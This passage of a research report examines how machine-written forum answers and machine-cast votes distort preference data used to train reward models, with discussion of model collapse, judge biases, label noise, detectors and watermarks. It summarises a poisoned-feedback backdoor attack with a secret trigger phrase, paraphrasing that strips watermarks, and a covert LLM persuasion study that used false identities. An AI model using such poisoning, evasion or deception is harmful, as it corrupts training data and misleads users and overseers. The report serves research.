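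The draws are not independent, because machine-written answers cluster in certain subreddits. Clustering means more of them are paired with each other, which lowers the share of pairs affected. If every page were either wholly human or wholly machine-written, 3% of answers would affect 3% of pairs. If no page had more than one machine-written answer, perhaps because a single account posted them all and never answered the same question twice, 3% of answers would affect 6% of pairs. The true share of affected pairs lies between *c* and 2*c*, provided that machine-written answers are as likely as human ones to end up in a pair.

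Machine-written answers may be more common in preference pairs than among answers overall. If 1,000 questions have one human answer each and 30 of them also receive a machine-written answer, only 2.9% of the answers are machine-written, but all 30 possible pairs contain one. Most Stack Exchange questions have a single answer, so the share of contaminated pairs there could exceed 2*c*, where *c* is the machine-written share of all answers.

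The effect also depends on how a dataset pairs answers. Wang and colleagues accept any two answers with different net votes, while SHP, the Stanford dataset of Reddit comments, uses the earliest comment on a page only as the losing answer. If people who paste in a chatbot's answer tend to post first, SHP's rule would train a reward model to give machine-written text lower scores, whatever readers thought of it.

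### The case for leaving them in

A preference pair that contains a machine-written answer can still be useful, because someone who upvotes that answer has expressed a preference. Most purpose-made preference datasets, such as HH-RLHF, consist of machine-written answers.

Machine-written answers may improve the data. Developers use reward models to score chatbots' answers, so a reward model trained only on human writing must score text unlike its training data. When Askell and colleagues replaced the worse Reddit comment in each pair with machine-written text, a model trained on the new pairs transferred better to two other tasks. Human comments can also teach a chatbot the wrong tone, as Banerjee and colleagues suspected SHP did.

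Pairs of one human and one machine-written answer also contain information that comparisons between two chatbots lack. If both chatbots miss the cause of a software error, the label can only show which wrong answer people preferred. On a forum, the human answer may come from someone who has fixed that error. A developer who deleted every machine-written answer from the dataset would lose these comparisons.

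This is a strong argument, and it rules out treating authorship alone as a defect. But it is strongest when readers can tell which answer is better. Companies that commission comparisons can tell their annotators to check facts, and they know which model wrote each answer. Forum voters follow no such instructions, and a developer who collects their votes later usually doesn't know who or what wrote each answer.

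### Polish without knowledge

Before chatbots, a detailed and well-organised answer took effort, and usually some knowledge of the subject. Readers who couldn't test an answer could reasonably judge it partly by how it was written. A chatbot can produce the same polish whether or not the answer is right, so a vote for a polished answer is now weaker evidence of the expertise behind it.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, and checked its answers against the accepted human ones. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and judged 77% to be wordier than necessary. Errors were more common for questions posted after ChatGPT's release (58%) than for older ones (47%), probably because the model had seen less about the newer subjects in training.

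Twelve programmers compared human and ChatGPT answers. They preferred the human answers 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%, but 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of the twelve said they made such mistakes because ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had convinced them.

The participants could run code and search the web, which many voters wouldn't bother to do. But they identified the ChatGPT answer about 81% of the time, so some may have chosen an answer based on whether they thought AI wrote it. The study measured preferences in a small experiment, not votes on Stack Overflow.

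The 52% error rate is also out of date, since current models write far better code than GPT-3.5. But Kabir and colleagues found that readers missed errors mostly when checking an answer required running code or reading long documentation. Better models make fewer errors, but those that remain may well be harder to spot.

### How readers vote on machine-written comments

La Cava and colleagues compared the net votes of human and machine-written comments on Reddit from 2022 to 2024. They compared only within the same subreddit and month, and only where they had at least 50 comments of each kind, which left 102 subreddit-months. For each one, they drew 1,000 random samples of human comments, each the same size as the machine-written set, and tested whether one group tended to score higher. They counted a difference only if it appeared in more than half of the 1,000 tests.

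The paper found no consistent difference in 76 of the 102 cases. Machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26, and the exception was r/worldnews in June 2023. (The paper's breakdown by subreddit adds up to only 24 of these higher-scoring cases.)

In the ten cases from r/relationship_advice, the probability that a machine-written comment outscored a human one was on average 28 percentage points higher than the probability of the reverse. If there were no ties, the machine-written comment would win 64% of comparisons.

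The evidence is weaker than the figure of 25 out of 26 suggests. Seven of the cases come from r/teenagers and begin in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when the detector may have been flagging repetitive comments by people. The comparison also doesn't control for topic, comment length or the author's popularity. In the group of communities that includes r/relationship_advice, the flagged comments averaged 339 words and the human ones 265, so readers may have favored the flagged comments for their length. Because about 2% of active users wrote all the flagged comments, a few popular accounts could have produced some of the results. Moderators may also have removed the worst machine-written comments before anyone counted their votes.

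Readers did not generally give machine-written comments lower scores than human ones, and in advice communities they may have given them higher scores. La Cava and colleagues also used classifiers to estimate the social purpose of each comment. In support communities, machine-written comments contained more emotional support and admiration, while human ones contained more facts and more comparisons with the writer's own experience. If this warmth attracted extra votes, a reward model trained on those votes would learn to score reassuring answers higher.

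Results from LinkedIn are similar but harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues found that posts with higher AI scores got more engagement, but these posts were also longer and more often asked for engagement. The share of posts asking for engagement was 7.5 percentage points higher in the top fifth by AI score than in the bottom fifth.

Evidence from Stack Overflow suggests the opposite. Kim and colleagues found that when people who had mostly asked questions began writing more answers, in a more AI-like style, the share of their answers accepted by askers dropped immediately by 2 percentage points, while the share for established answerers rose by about 2.3 points. Harder questions and more competition from other answers did not appear to explain the drop, which leaves mistakes in the answers or growing trust in established answerers as possible reasons.

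The two sites may differ because an asker on Stack Overflow can run the code, whereas nobody can quickly test relationship advice. If so, acceptance by the asker should guard against well-written but wrong answers better than ordinary votes do. That would favour the Anthropic recipe, which generally gives acceptance more weight than *WorldPM* does.

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested readers' reactions more directly on r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to comments that change it. From late 2024 to early 2025, their accounts posted more than a thousand comments written by language models without disclosing this. Their draft paper reported that these comments won deltas at three to six times the human rate. Moderators objected that users had not consented and that some accounts had used false identities, such as a trauma counsellor, and the researchers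 decided not to publish.

A delta records persuasion, not accuracy, and the human rate includes many casual comments by people who weren't trying hard. But the invented counsellor shows how a vote can mislead. A reader may sensibly give extra weight to professional experience, and a dataset would record that reader's approval even though the experience was made up.

### What a reward model would learn

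A reward model can learn a bonus for machine-like style even if few pairs contain one human answer and one machine-written answer. If readers choose the machine-written answer in 64% of these mixed pairs, that corresponds to a score difference of 0.58 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Pairs of human answers hardly dilute the bonus if neither answer has the style, because they contain no information about it. The proportion of machine-written answers would then affect how quickly the model learns the bonus more than how large it becomes.

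A flat bonus for style would do little harm in training a chatbot, because all of its candidate answers would receive the bonus and only differences between scores matter. A bonus that grows with the amount of style would be harmful, because the chatbot could raise its score by adding headings or kind remarks. Wang and colleagues found that their reward models gave less weight to length and formatting when trained on more data, but that may depend on having voters who reward substance.

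If both answers in a pair come from the same few chatbots, they will often make the same points in the same order. The label then reflects small differences or chance, and the reward model is never trained on the unusual answer that someone with direct experience might have given.

### Training on earlier models' text

Votes on machine-written answers also let one generation of chatbots influence the next. A chatbot writes an answer, someone posts it, and readers vote on it. A developer trains a reward model on the votes and uses it to tune a new chatbot, whose answers then appear on the same forum.

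The best-known warning about such loops concerns text rather than votes. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare cases in the tails of the distribution and then degenerate. Researchers call this model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to gradually losing information about the real data.

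Sampling can leave rare answers out of the training data. Suppose one answer in 10,000 mentions an unusual but correct fix. A random sample of 10,000 answers will miss it 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fix can't learn it from that data, and neither can any later model trained on that model's output.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that this result depends on discarding the original data. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. The error on held-out stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier ones. The larger amount of data only partly explained the difference, because models trained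 on growing collections of only new stories still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a version of this for linear regression. If new data replace the old, each generation adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If new data are added to the old, generation *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the data and adds error proportional to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded.

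The reply has limits. The language experiment shows that models can stay close to their starting data, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original children's stories, so it doesn't show that models preserve the full variety of human writing. In a similar test on face images, accumulation slowed the damage without stopping it, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), citing work by Kazdan and colleagues, adds that a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained only on real data.

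Forums mostly accumulate data because old answers stay online, which protects knowledge about old subjects. But if chatbots write most of the answers on a new subject, such as software released in 2026, there is no archive of older human answers to keep the models close to what people would write.

### Training on text that people selected

Gerstgrasser and colleagues left out selection, which matters on forums because votes favour some texts over others. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out its effects in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example was Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt and lets the user choose one to enlarge. In their theory, a model produces several candidates, a person picks one according to a version of the Bradley-Terry model for more than two options, and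 the next model trains on the picks.

When people choose from a very large number of candidates, each round changes the probability of an output *x* as follows:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) \times \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r} \text{ over the outputs of model } t}$$

Here $r(x)$ is the score for how much people like $x$. Outputs that people like more than average become more common, and this advantage compounds over rounds. Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often, and people prefer the first by only 52.5% to 47.5%, a score difference of 0.1. The first style makes up 73% of outputs after 10 rounds and 95% after 30.

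Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average score rises towards the highest available and the variation in scores disappears. They also showed that, under the formula above, *t* rounds of selection have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1/*t*. So a developer who trains a language model on popular forum posts partly optimises it for votes, even without building a reward model. With each round, the equivalent penalty weakens and the model can drift further from where it began.

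Selection helps if votes track quality, but it also amplifies side effects. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues favoured images that a classifier could identify with confidence. Some kinds of image became much more common than others, presumably because the classifier was surer about them, even though the rule didn't explicitly favour any kind. When the researchers mixed in two real images for every generated one, the proportions stayed roughly even and the average score still rose. Their guarantee that the model stays close to the real data requires a larger share of real data when people choose from more candidates. When people choose between two, selected machine-made data must make up less than half of the training set.

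People's tastes may change as well. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assumed that preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. Without real data, the outcome depends on the starting point. In their simulation, an initial preference for aeroplanes raised their share of generated images from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, while an initial preference for cats led to mostly cat images. When real images made up 90% of the training data, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

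Wei and colleagues' proof covers much less than their simulation. At the settings they used, the proof applies only if generated data is less than one part in ten billion. They describe this condition as conservative. The evidence that realistic mixtures are stable comes from their experiments, in which software made the choices in place of people.

On a real forum, companies also select what their chatbots write before the public votes on it. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, modelled this as alternating selection by a model's owner and the public, whose choices include upvotes. If some outputs are ideal for both, only those survive in the long run. If none are, the owner determines which outputs survive and the public picks its favourites among them. Variety disappears fastest when the two agree completely, so a reward model that matched voters perfectly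 would speed up the loss.

These results assume that synthetic data eventually swamp the original data and that the public has one fixed set of preferences. Real voters disagree, which may help preserve variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) finds that variety can survive retraining when selection balances several preferences. Forum vote totals tend to hide this disagreement because they combine everyone's votes into one number. Several companies' chatbots also write for the same forums, and *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies how selection can go wrong when models learn from one another's output.

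### When the reward model is part of the loop

The theories above treat the preference score as given, but developers have to estimate it with a reward model, which can pick up errors when chatbot answers feed back into its training data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study what happens when developers keep retraining a reward model on the latest chatbot's answers. Suppose the reward model scores confident but empty answers too highly. Training makes the chatbot write more of them, so they fill the next round of comparisons. Gauthier and colleagues show that retraining on the new labels can reinforce the mistake instead of correcting it, which they call alignment collapse.

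During the chatbot's training, their remedy lowers the scores of answers that the current reward model overrates and raises the scores of those it underrates. They tested it over 500 rounds on a chatbot with 1 billion parameters, using another language model to label preferences. A separate model then judged answers to 817 questions. Leaving out ties, the corrected chatbot beat the standard one 63% of the time when the correction could use the labelling model's preferences directly, and 55% of the time when it had to estimate the error from changes in the reward model.

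The second, more realistic result is a small gain. The experiment was also small and had no human voters. In simpler simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model had too little capacity to represent what people wanted, so the large reward models that companies train may be less vulnerable.

Forum data differ helpfully from this loop because they include old human answers and their labels come from readers who have no connection to the reward model. If a chatbot learns to write empty answers and readers vote them down, those votes can be used to train the next reward model to score such answers lower. But readers can only correct faults they notice. When a wrong answer is polished enough to fool them too, their votes confirm the reward model's mistake.

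## What do machine votes do to the labels?

When software casts some of a forum's votes, the label on a preference pair mixes what people prefer with what the software prefers. Say that people favour answer A over answer B with probability *p*, machine voters favour A with probability *q*, and machines cast a share *e* of the votes. The observed support for A is then

$$s = (1 - e)\,p + e\,q$$

This treats every vote as a choice between the two answers, a simplification that Cho and colleagues also make when they discount narrow wins.

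With *p* = 0.6, random machine votes (*q* = 0.5) never reverse the majority. If machines cast 20% of the votes, A's support falls from 60% to 58%, and even at 90% it is still 51%. Biased votes do much more damage. If machine voters favour B nine times in ten (*q* = 0.1), a 20% share brings A down to exactly 50%, and any larger share makes B the winner. When people prefer A and machines prefer B, the label flips once

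$$e > \frac{p - 0.5}{p - q}$$

A shared bias therefore matters more than the number of machine votes. How evenly people are divided also matters. If only 52% of them prefer A, the same biased voters flip the label with about 5% of the votes, which is within the possible range for Reddit.

The formula gives the support to expect from a large number of voters, but most pairs have few. With few votes, even random machine voting causes some extra errors by chance. This table shows how often A ends up ahead if *p* = 0.6 and each vote is independent:

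| Voters | 9 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 73% | 98% |
| 30% machine votes, cast at random | 67% | 92% |
| 30% machine votes, nine in ten for B | 38% | 16% |

Collecting more votes helps human votes outweigh random machine votes. But if the machines share a strong bias, more votes make the wrong label more likely, because the right label is less likely to win by chance.

### Machine voters repeat each other's mistakes

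Machine voters with no overall bias can still flip labels if they make the same mistakes. A thousand people who ask one assistant about the same two answers will get much the same advice. If the advice is wrong, *q* is close to 0 for that pair, even if the assistant's errors balance out across the site.

Researchers have measured this in panels of language models that judge the same items. They convert *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

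$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always go wrong together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item.

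Using different models helps only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so its 21 judges provided about as much evidence as 2.6 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, and shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training runs.

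At the average correlation in *SynthAVE*, 0.36, even an unlimited number of judges would provide no more information than about 2.8 independent ones (1/0.36). People share misconceptions too, so human votes also provide less information than the same number of independent votes. But machine votes have an unusually strong common cause, because millions of people consult the same few assistants.

### A taste for machine-written text

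If machine voters also lean in a consistent direction, their votes can distort a whole dataset. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, looked for one such leaning. They gave five language models two descriptions of each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models saw each pair in both orders and were asked which product, paper or film to choose. For comparison, 13 research assistants chose between the same kinds of text without knowing who or what had written them.

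The last column below puts these results into the formula, counting everyone who did not choose the machine-written text as a vote for the human one:

| Machine-written text | Chosen by people | Chosen by models | Machine votes needed to flip the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 49% | 60% | 9% |
| GPT-4, papers | 61% | 78% | same winner |
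| GPT-4, films | 58% | 70% | same winner |
| GPT-3.5, films | 57% | 56% | same winner |

In half the cases, people and models preferred the same text, so machine votes would have changed the margin but not the winner. The 9% figure is the least reliable, because it depends on a near-tie among about six people. The product results are harder to dismiss, although a product advertisement is not much like an answer on Stack Overflow.

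*Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025) questioned whether the models were responding to AI authorship itself. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the models may have been responding to a characteristic style, and defines the bias as how much more the models prefer machine-written text than people do. For forum labels, the reason for this difference matters less than its existence, because any difference between machine and human votes can change the result.

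The models also seem to share the same taste. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the same data to see whether each model favoured its own writing. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. The extra preference for a model's own text averaged 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. If the result is right, assistants from rival companies would often push votes in the same direction.

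All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different now. The size also depends on the kind of writing. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), language models compared human and AI passages in various literary styles. They chose the AI passage 49.7% of the time without labels, 39.6% with correct labels, and 62.7% when the labels were swapped. An assistant reading a forum might therefore mark down a post that other users have accused of being AI, whatever its quality.

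### Other biases of machine judges

There is good evidence that 2026 models favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question.

To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. In simulated conversations with patients, the difference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias.

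Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, got a more mixed result. They used pairs of answers that two other models had scored as equally good. They then compared how often a judge chose its own answer with how often it chose a given answer when it had written neither. Of 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against its own answers, whereas the newer Claude models in the medical study favoured theirs. The two studies differ in their models, questions and measures, so it is risky to assume that any particular assistant votes for its own answers.

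Models may favor answers from their own family partly because the text is more familiar. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four older families of open models judge each other's answers, but no model judged its own. An answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from other judges. After they accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. They caution that this doesn't prove predictability was the cause.

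Longer answers also have an advantage. Ansari and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which language models gave long medical answers high scores even when the answers were paired with unrelated questions. Instructions can affect this bias. Wang and colleagues tested their chatbots with two automated judges. One was told only to choose the best answer from a human point of view, and its verdicts correlated closely with answer length. The other was told to consider whether an answer was concise, and correcting for length changed its results little. Telling an assistant to "upvote the better answer" is similar to the first judge's instructions.

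The order of the answers can matter even more. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, and 55.4% of their verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the answers. The direction of this bias varies between models. In the data Żatuchin re-analysed, models chose the first answer between 11% and 92% of the time. These figures also come from older models. Since forums usually put the highest-scoring answer first, an assistant biased towards the first answer would tend to vote for whichever was already winning.

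Better prompting can reduce some of these biases. Yang and colleagues had models compare answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before giving a verdict, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% among the more biased models. A company that uses language models as judges can write such prompts, but a forum can't control how its users' assistants judge answers.

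### How few votes decide a label

Forum labels are easy to change because so few votes support them. Wang and colleagues found that most answers on Stack Exchange have fewer than ten upvotes and many have none. If two answers are tied at zero, one upvote creates a label. If one answer leads by a single vote, one account can reverse the label by upvoting the other answer and downvoting the leader.

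Developers could drop the close pairs, but they would lose useful data. Wang and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in votes and trained a reward model on each group. These are the resulting scores on four of their benchmarks:

| Difference in votes | PPE, visitors' choices | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 75.2 |
| 3–5 | 62.6 | 76.7 | 84.2 | 73.6 |
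| 6–10 | 62.3 | 76.1 | 85.5 | 73.2 |
| 11 or more | 62.5 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 71.1 |

Pairs with the closest vote counts gave the worst result on RewardBench but the best on RM-Bench, and made little difference on other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues therefore saw no need to require a wider margin. That is reasonable if people cast the votes, but these pairs, which are about as useful as the rest, are also the easiest for machine votes to flip. The logarithm in the Anthropic recipe doesn't protect them either, because it gives the first few votes the most weight.

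A machine vote can also influence the people who vote after it. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some new comments on a social news site an upvote as soon as they appeared. The upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. An initial downvote had no comparable lasting effect, because other readers tended to correct it.

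Deleting a machine vote later therefore doesn't undo all its effects. The human votes it attracted remain, and they come from real accounts with nothing suspicious about them. In the formula, *p* itself has changed, so even a dataset with every machine vote removed could contain labels that machine votes helped determine.

Large vote totals don't necessarily protect a ranking either. Chatbot Arena publishes a ranking of chatbots based on visitors' votes. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated manipulation using about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a chosen model's position. Models with similar scores are easy to reorder. Developers also use these votes to test reward models, so manipulated votes could make a worse reward model look better.

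Rankings that rely on machine judges are similarly sensitive to bias. Awuni and colleagues compared the average same-family advantage they found, 6.7 percentage points, with the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a ranking judged by a language model. The advantage was larger than eight of the nine gaps, half of which were about 1 point or less. A bias of this size could therefore reorder most of the ranking, though they did not show that the ranking was wrong.

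### How much label error can training absorb?

A reward model can learn from data with many random errors. If each label is wrong with probability *n*, a true preference *P* appears in the data as

$$P' = (1 - 2n)\,P + n$$

An error rate of *n* has the same effect as a share 2*n* of random votes in the mixed-label formula. At an error rate of 20%, a preference of 0.9 appears as 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05, but the better answer still scores higher. The developer mainly needs more data. For closely matched answers, it takes about 2.8 times as many pairs to measure the difference equally well.

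When labelling errors consistently favour a trait, the reward model learns to favour it too. For example, people might choose the longer of two equally good answers half the time. If machine votes decide 10% of the labels and always favour the longer answer, it wins 55% of the time. The reward model then learns a bonus of 0.2 for length, and collecting more pairs with the same mixture of human and machine votes doesn't reduce it.

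In filtering experiments, Wang and colleagues found that contrary labels did little harm within a large sample, but training on them alone taught a model almost the opposite preference. A model trained only on pairs where an existing reward model strongly disagreed with the voters chose the better answer just 15.8% of the time on RewardBench. The model trained on the full sample of 2 million pairs, including the disputed ones, scored 85.9, compared with 86.9 for the model trained without them.

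Most of the sample presumably pointed the other way and outweighed the disputed labels. This tolerance may have limits, since the same kind of filter raised Quora's score by more than 16 points. The researchers regard the disputed labels as real human preferences rather than errors, so these results are only indirect evidence about machine votes.

Deliberately added errors have done more damage in other experiments. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tuned models to write summaries and hold conversations, and found that raising the error rate in the preference data by 10 percentage points could lower a tuned model's win rate by 30 points. Random errors can do this much damage even though they leave the true ranking recoverable in principle.

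Targeted errors can do damage at much lower rates. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr altered about 0.5% of the training pairs, adding a secret phrase to the prompts and reversing the labels. When the phrase was present, the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers fell from 75% to 44%. They had to alter about 5% of the pairs for the effect to reach the finished chatbot. The ordinary biases of assistants are much less precise than this deliberate attack, but it shows that an overall error rate is a poor guide to the harm in a particular part of the data.

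### What robust training can recover

Several training methods are designed to allow for wrong labels. Conservative DPO assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong and trains the model to be less certain about each one. Robust DPO reweights the loss so that errors at the assumed rate should cancel out on average. Cho and colleagues compared both with their own vote-based method on SHP.

The table shows how often each tuned version of LLaMA 7B beat its own starting point on Reddit questions:

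| Method | Assumed error rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | – | 42.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 10% | 42.3% |
| Conservative DPO | 30% | 48.4% |
| Robust DPO | 10% | 36.5% |
| Robust DPO | 30% | 39.6% |
| Cho and colleagues' method | from the votes | 51.8% |

Conservative DPO recovered most of the loss at the higher assumed error rate, while robust DPO made the results worse at both rates. The experiment didn't test machine votes, and because nobody knew the true error rate in these labels, it can't show how well either method works when the assumed rate is correct.

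Cho and colleagues' method did best, but it could be especially vulnerable to fake votes because it treats larger vote margins as clearer preferences. If answer A has 5 votes and answer B has 6, the method estimates a 46% probability that people prefer A. Twenty fake upvotes for A would raise the estimate to 79%, turning a near tie into a clear preference for A.

In theory, a developer could correct for machine votes by solving the mixed-label formula for what people prefer:

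$$p = \frac{s - e\,q}{1 - e}$$

Estimating human preference from the vote totals requires knowing both how many votes came from machines and which way they leaned. Suppose A receives 50% of all votes, machines cast 20% of the votes, and 90% of the machine votes go to B. Human support for A is then 60%. A developer who knows the 20% share but assumes that the machines voted at random would get 50% and conclude that people had no preference.

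## Can detectors remove the machine-written posts?

Machine-written answers should be easier to remove from a dataset than machine votes, because a detector can analyze their text. The best detectors of 2026 make very few mistakes on long texts written entirely by a chatbot. They do worse on short posts, on human drafts that a chatbot reworded, and on text from some models released after the detectors were trained.

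### How detectors work

Statistical detectors rely on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, started from the idea that chatbots lean towards probable words, while people choose words for what they want to say. Their detector works in three steps:

1. At each position in the text, a language model proposes thousands of alternative words that could have followed the same preceding text.
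2. The detector calculates the log probability of the real text and of the alternatives.
3. It measures how far the real text lies above the average alternative:

$$d = \frac{\log p(\text{text}) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average log probability of the alternatives and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If the passage has a log probability of −200, and the alternatives average −230 with a standard deviation of 10, then *d* is 3. Bao and colleagues found that machine-written passages typically scored around 3 and human ones close to 0. An earlier method, DetectGPT, used a second model to rewrite parts of the passage about a hundred times and scored each version separately. Bao and colleagues' method proposes alternatives one word at a time, which made it about 340 times faster.

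Statistical detectors such as Fast-DetectGPT need no training examples. La Cava and colleagues chose Fast-DetectGPT for Reddit partly because classifiers trained on news or essays tend to do worse on conversation.

Trained classifiers learn from examples to distinguish human writing from machine writing. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) built several by training a small language model on human-written scientific abstracts and chatbots' rewrites of them. They then set the threshold so that the classifier would wrongly flag 1% of 30,925 other human abstracts. Pangram's commercial detector is also a trained classifier. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), it splits a text into segments, scores each one, and combines the scores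 into a label for the whole text.

General-purpose chatbots have recently become good detectors too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots one text at a time and asked them to list the evidence before judging who wrote it. The method cost $27 per 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $376 for Pangram. At Pangram's standard price of 5 cents per 100 words, screening a million 100-word answers would cost about $50,000.

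### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a company adds to text as its model writes it. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe Google's version, SynthID-Text, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Before the model chooses each word, the software combines the last few words with a secret key to produce a random seed. The seed assigns every possible next word a 0 or a 1 for each round of a tournament. The model then draws several candidates from its usual probabilities and pairs them off. In each pair, the candidate with the higher number for that round wins, and ties are broken at random. With three rounds, eight candidates become four, then two, then one.

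Anyone with the key can work out the same numbers later and average them over a text. Ordinary text averages about 0.5. In a watermarked text, the winner of a contest between two different words has a 1 three times in four, so the average is higher. But if the model is almost certain of the next word, both candidates are usually the same and the contest doesn't raise the average. Short answers provide little evidence, as do predictable passages such as a standard line of code.

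Google compared users' feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality from watermarking. The main weakness of watermarks is that some machine-written text doesn't carry one. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) found no sign of the watermark in Gemini 1.5 Flash's interface for developers, although Google had added it to Gemini's website and app. People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave a watermark out.

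Rewriting also weakens watermarks. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had a language model paraphrase watermarked passages several times. The detection rate for an earlier kind of watermark fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) found that paraphrasing and summarising also weaken the SynthID-Text watermark.

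Coverage may improve, because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content, and *Watermarking* (2026) proposes a way to audit their compliance. But nobody can watermark the unmarked answers people have already posted since 2022.

### Accuracy in recent tests

Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 36,427 documents, including essays, news, fiction and web text. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works at Pangram, but a smaller test points the same way. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 machine-written ones, some of them Reddit posts. (A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still have a 13% chance of getting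 all 200 right.)

Detectors are less accurate when a person supplies the ideas and a chatbot writes or polishes the text. In a sample of these texts, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the prose as AI-written 81% of the time, and a trained classifier called ProseLens did so 48% of the time. Some of these misses are reasonable, since the most lightly edited texts in one collection differed from the originals in only about 2% of their words. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these texts because Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a certain amount.

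Nakajima and Mizuno tested an earlier version of Pangram, 3.3.2, on reworded text. They had 23 models reduce human abstracts to key points and write new abstracts from them. Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. But it labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest in the test. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars missed more than two thirds of each model's rewrites. Pangram reported 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text when it announced version 3.0, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026).

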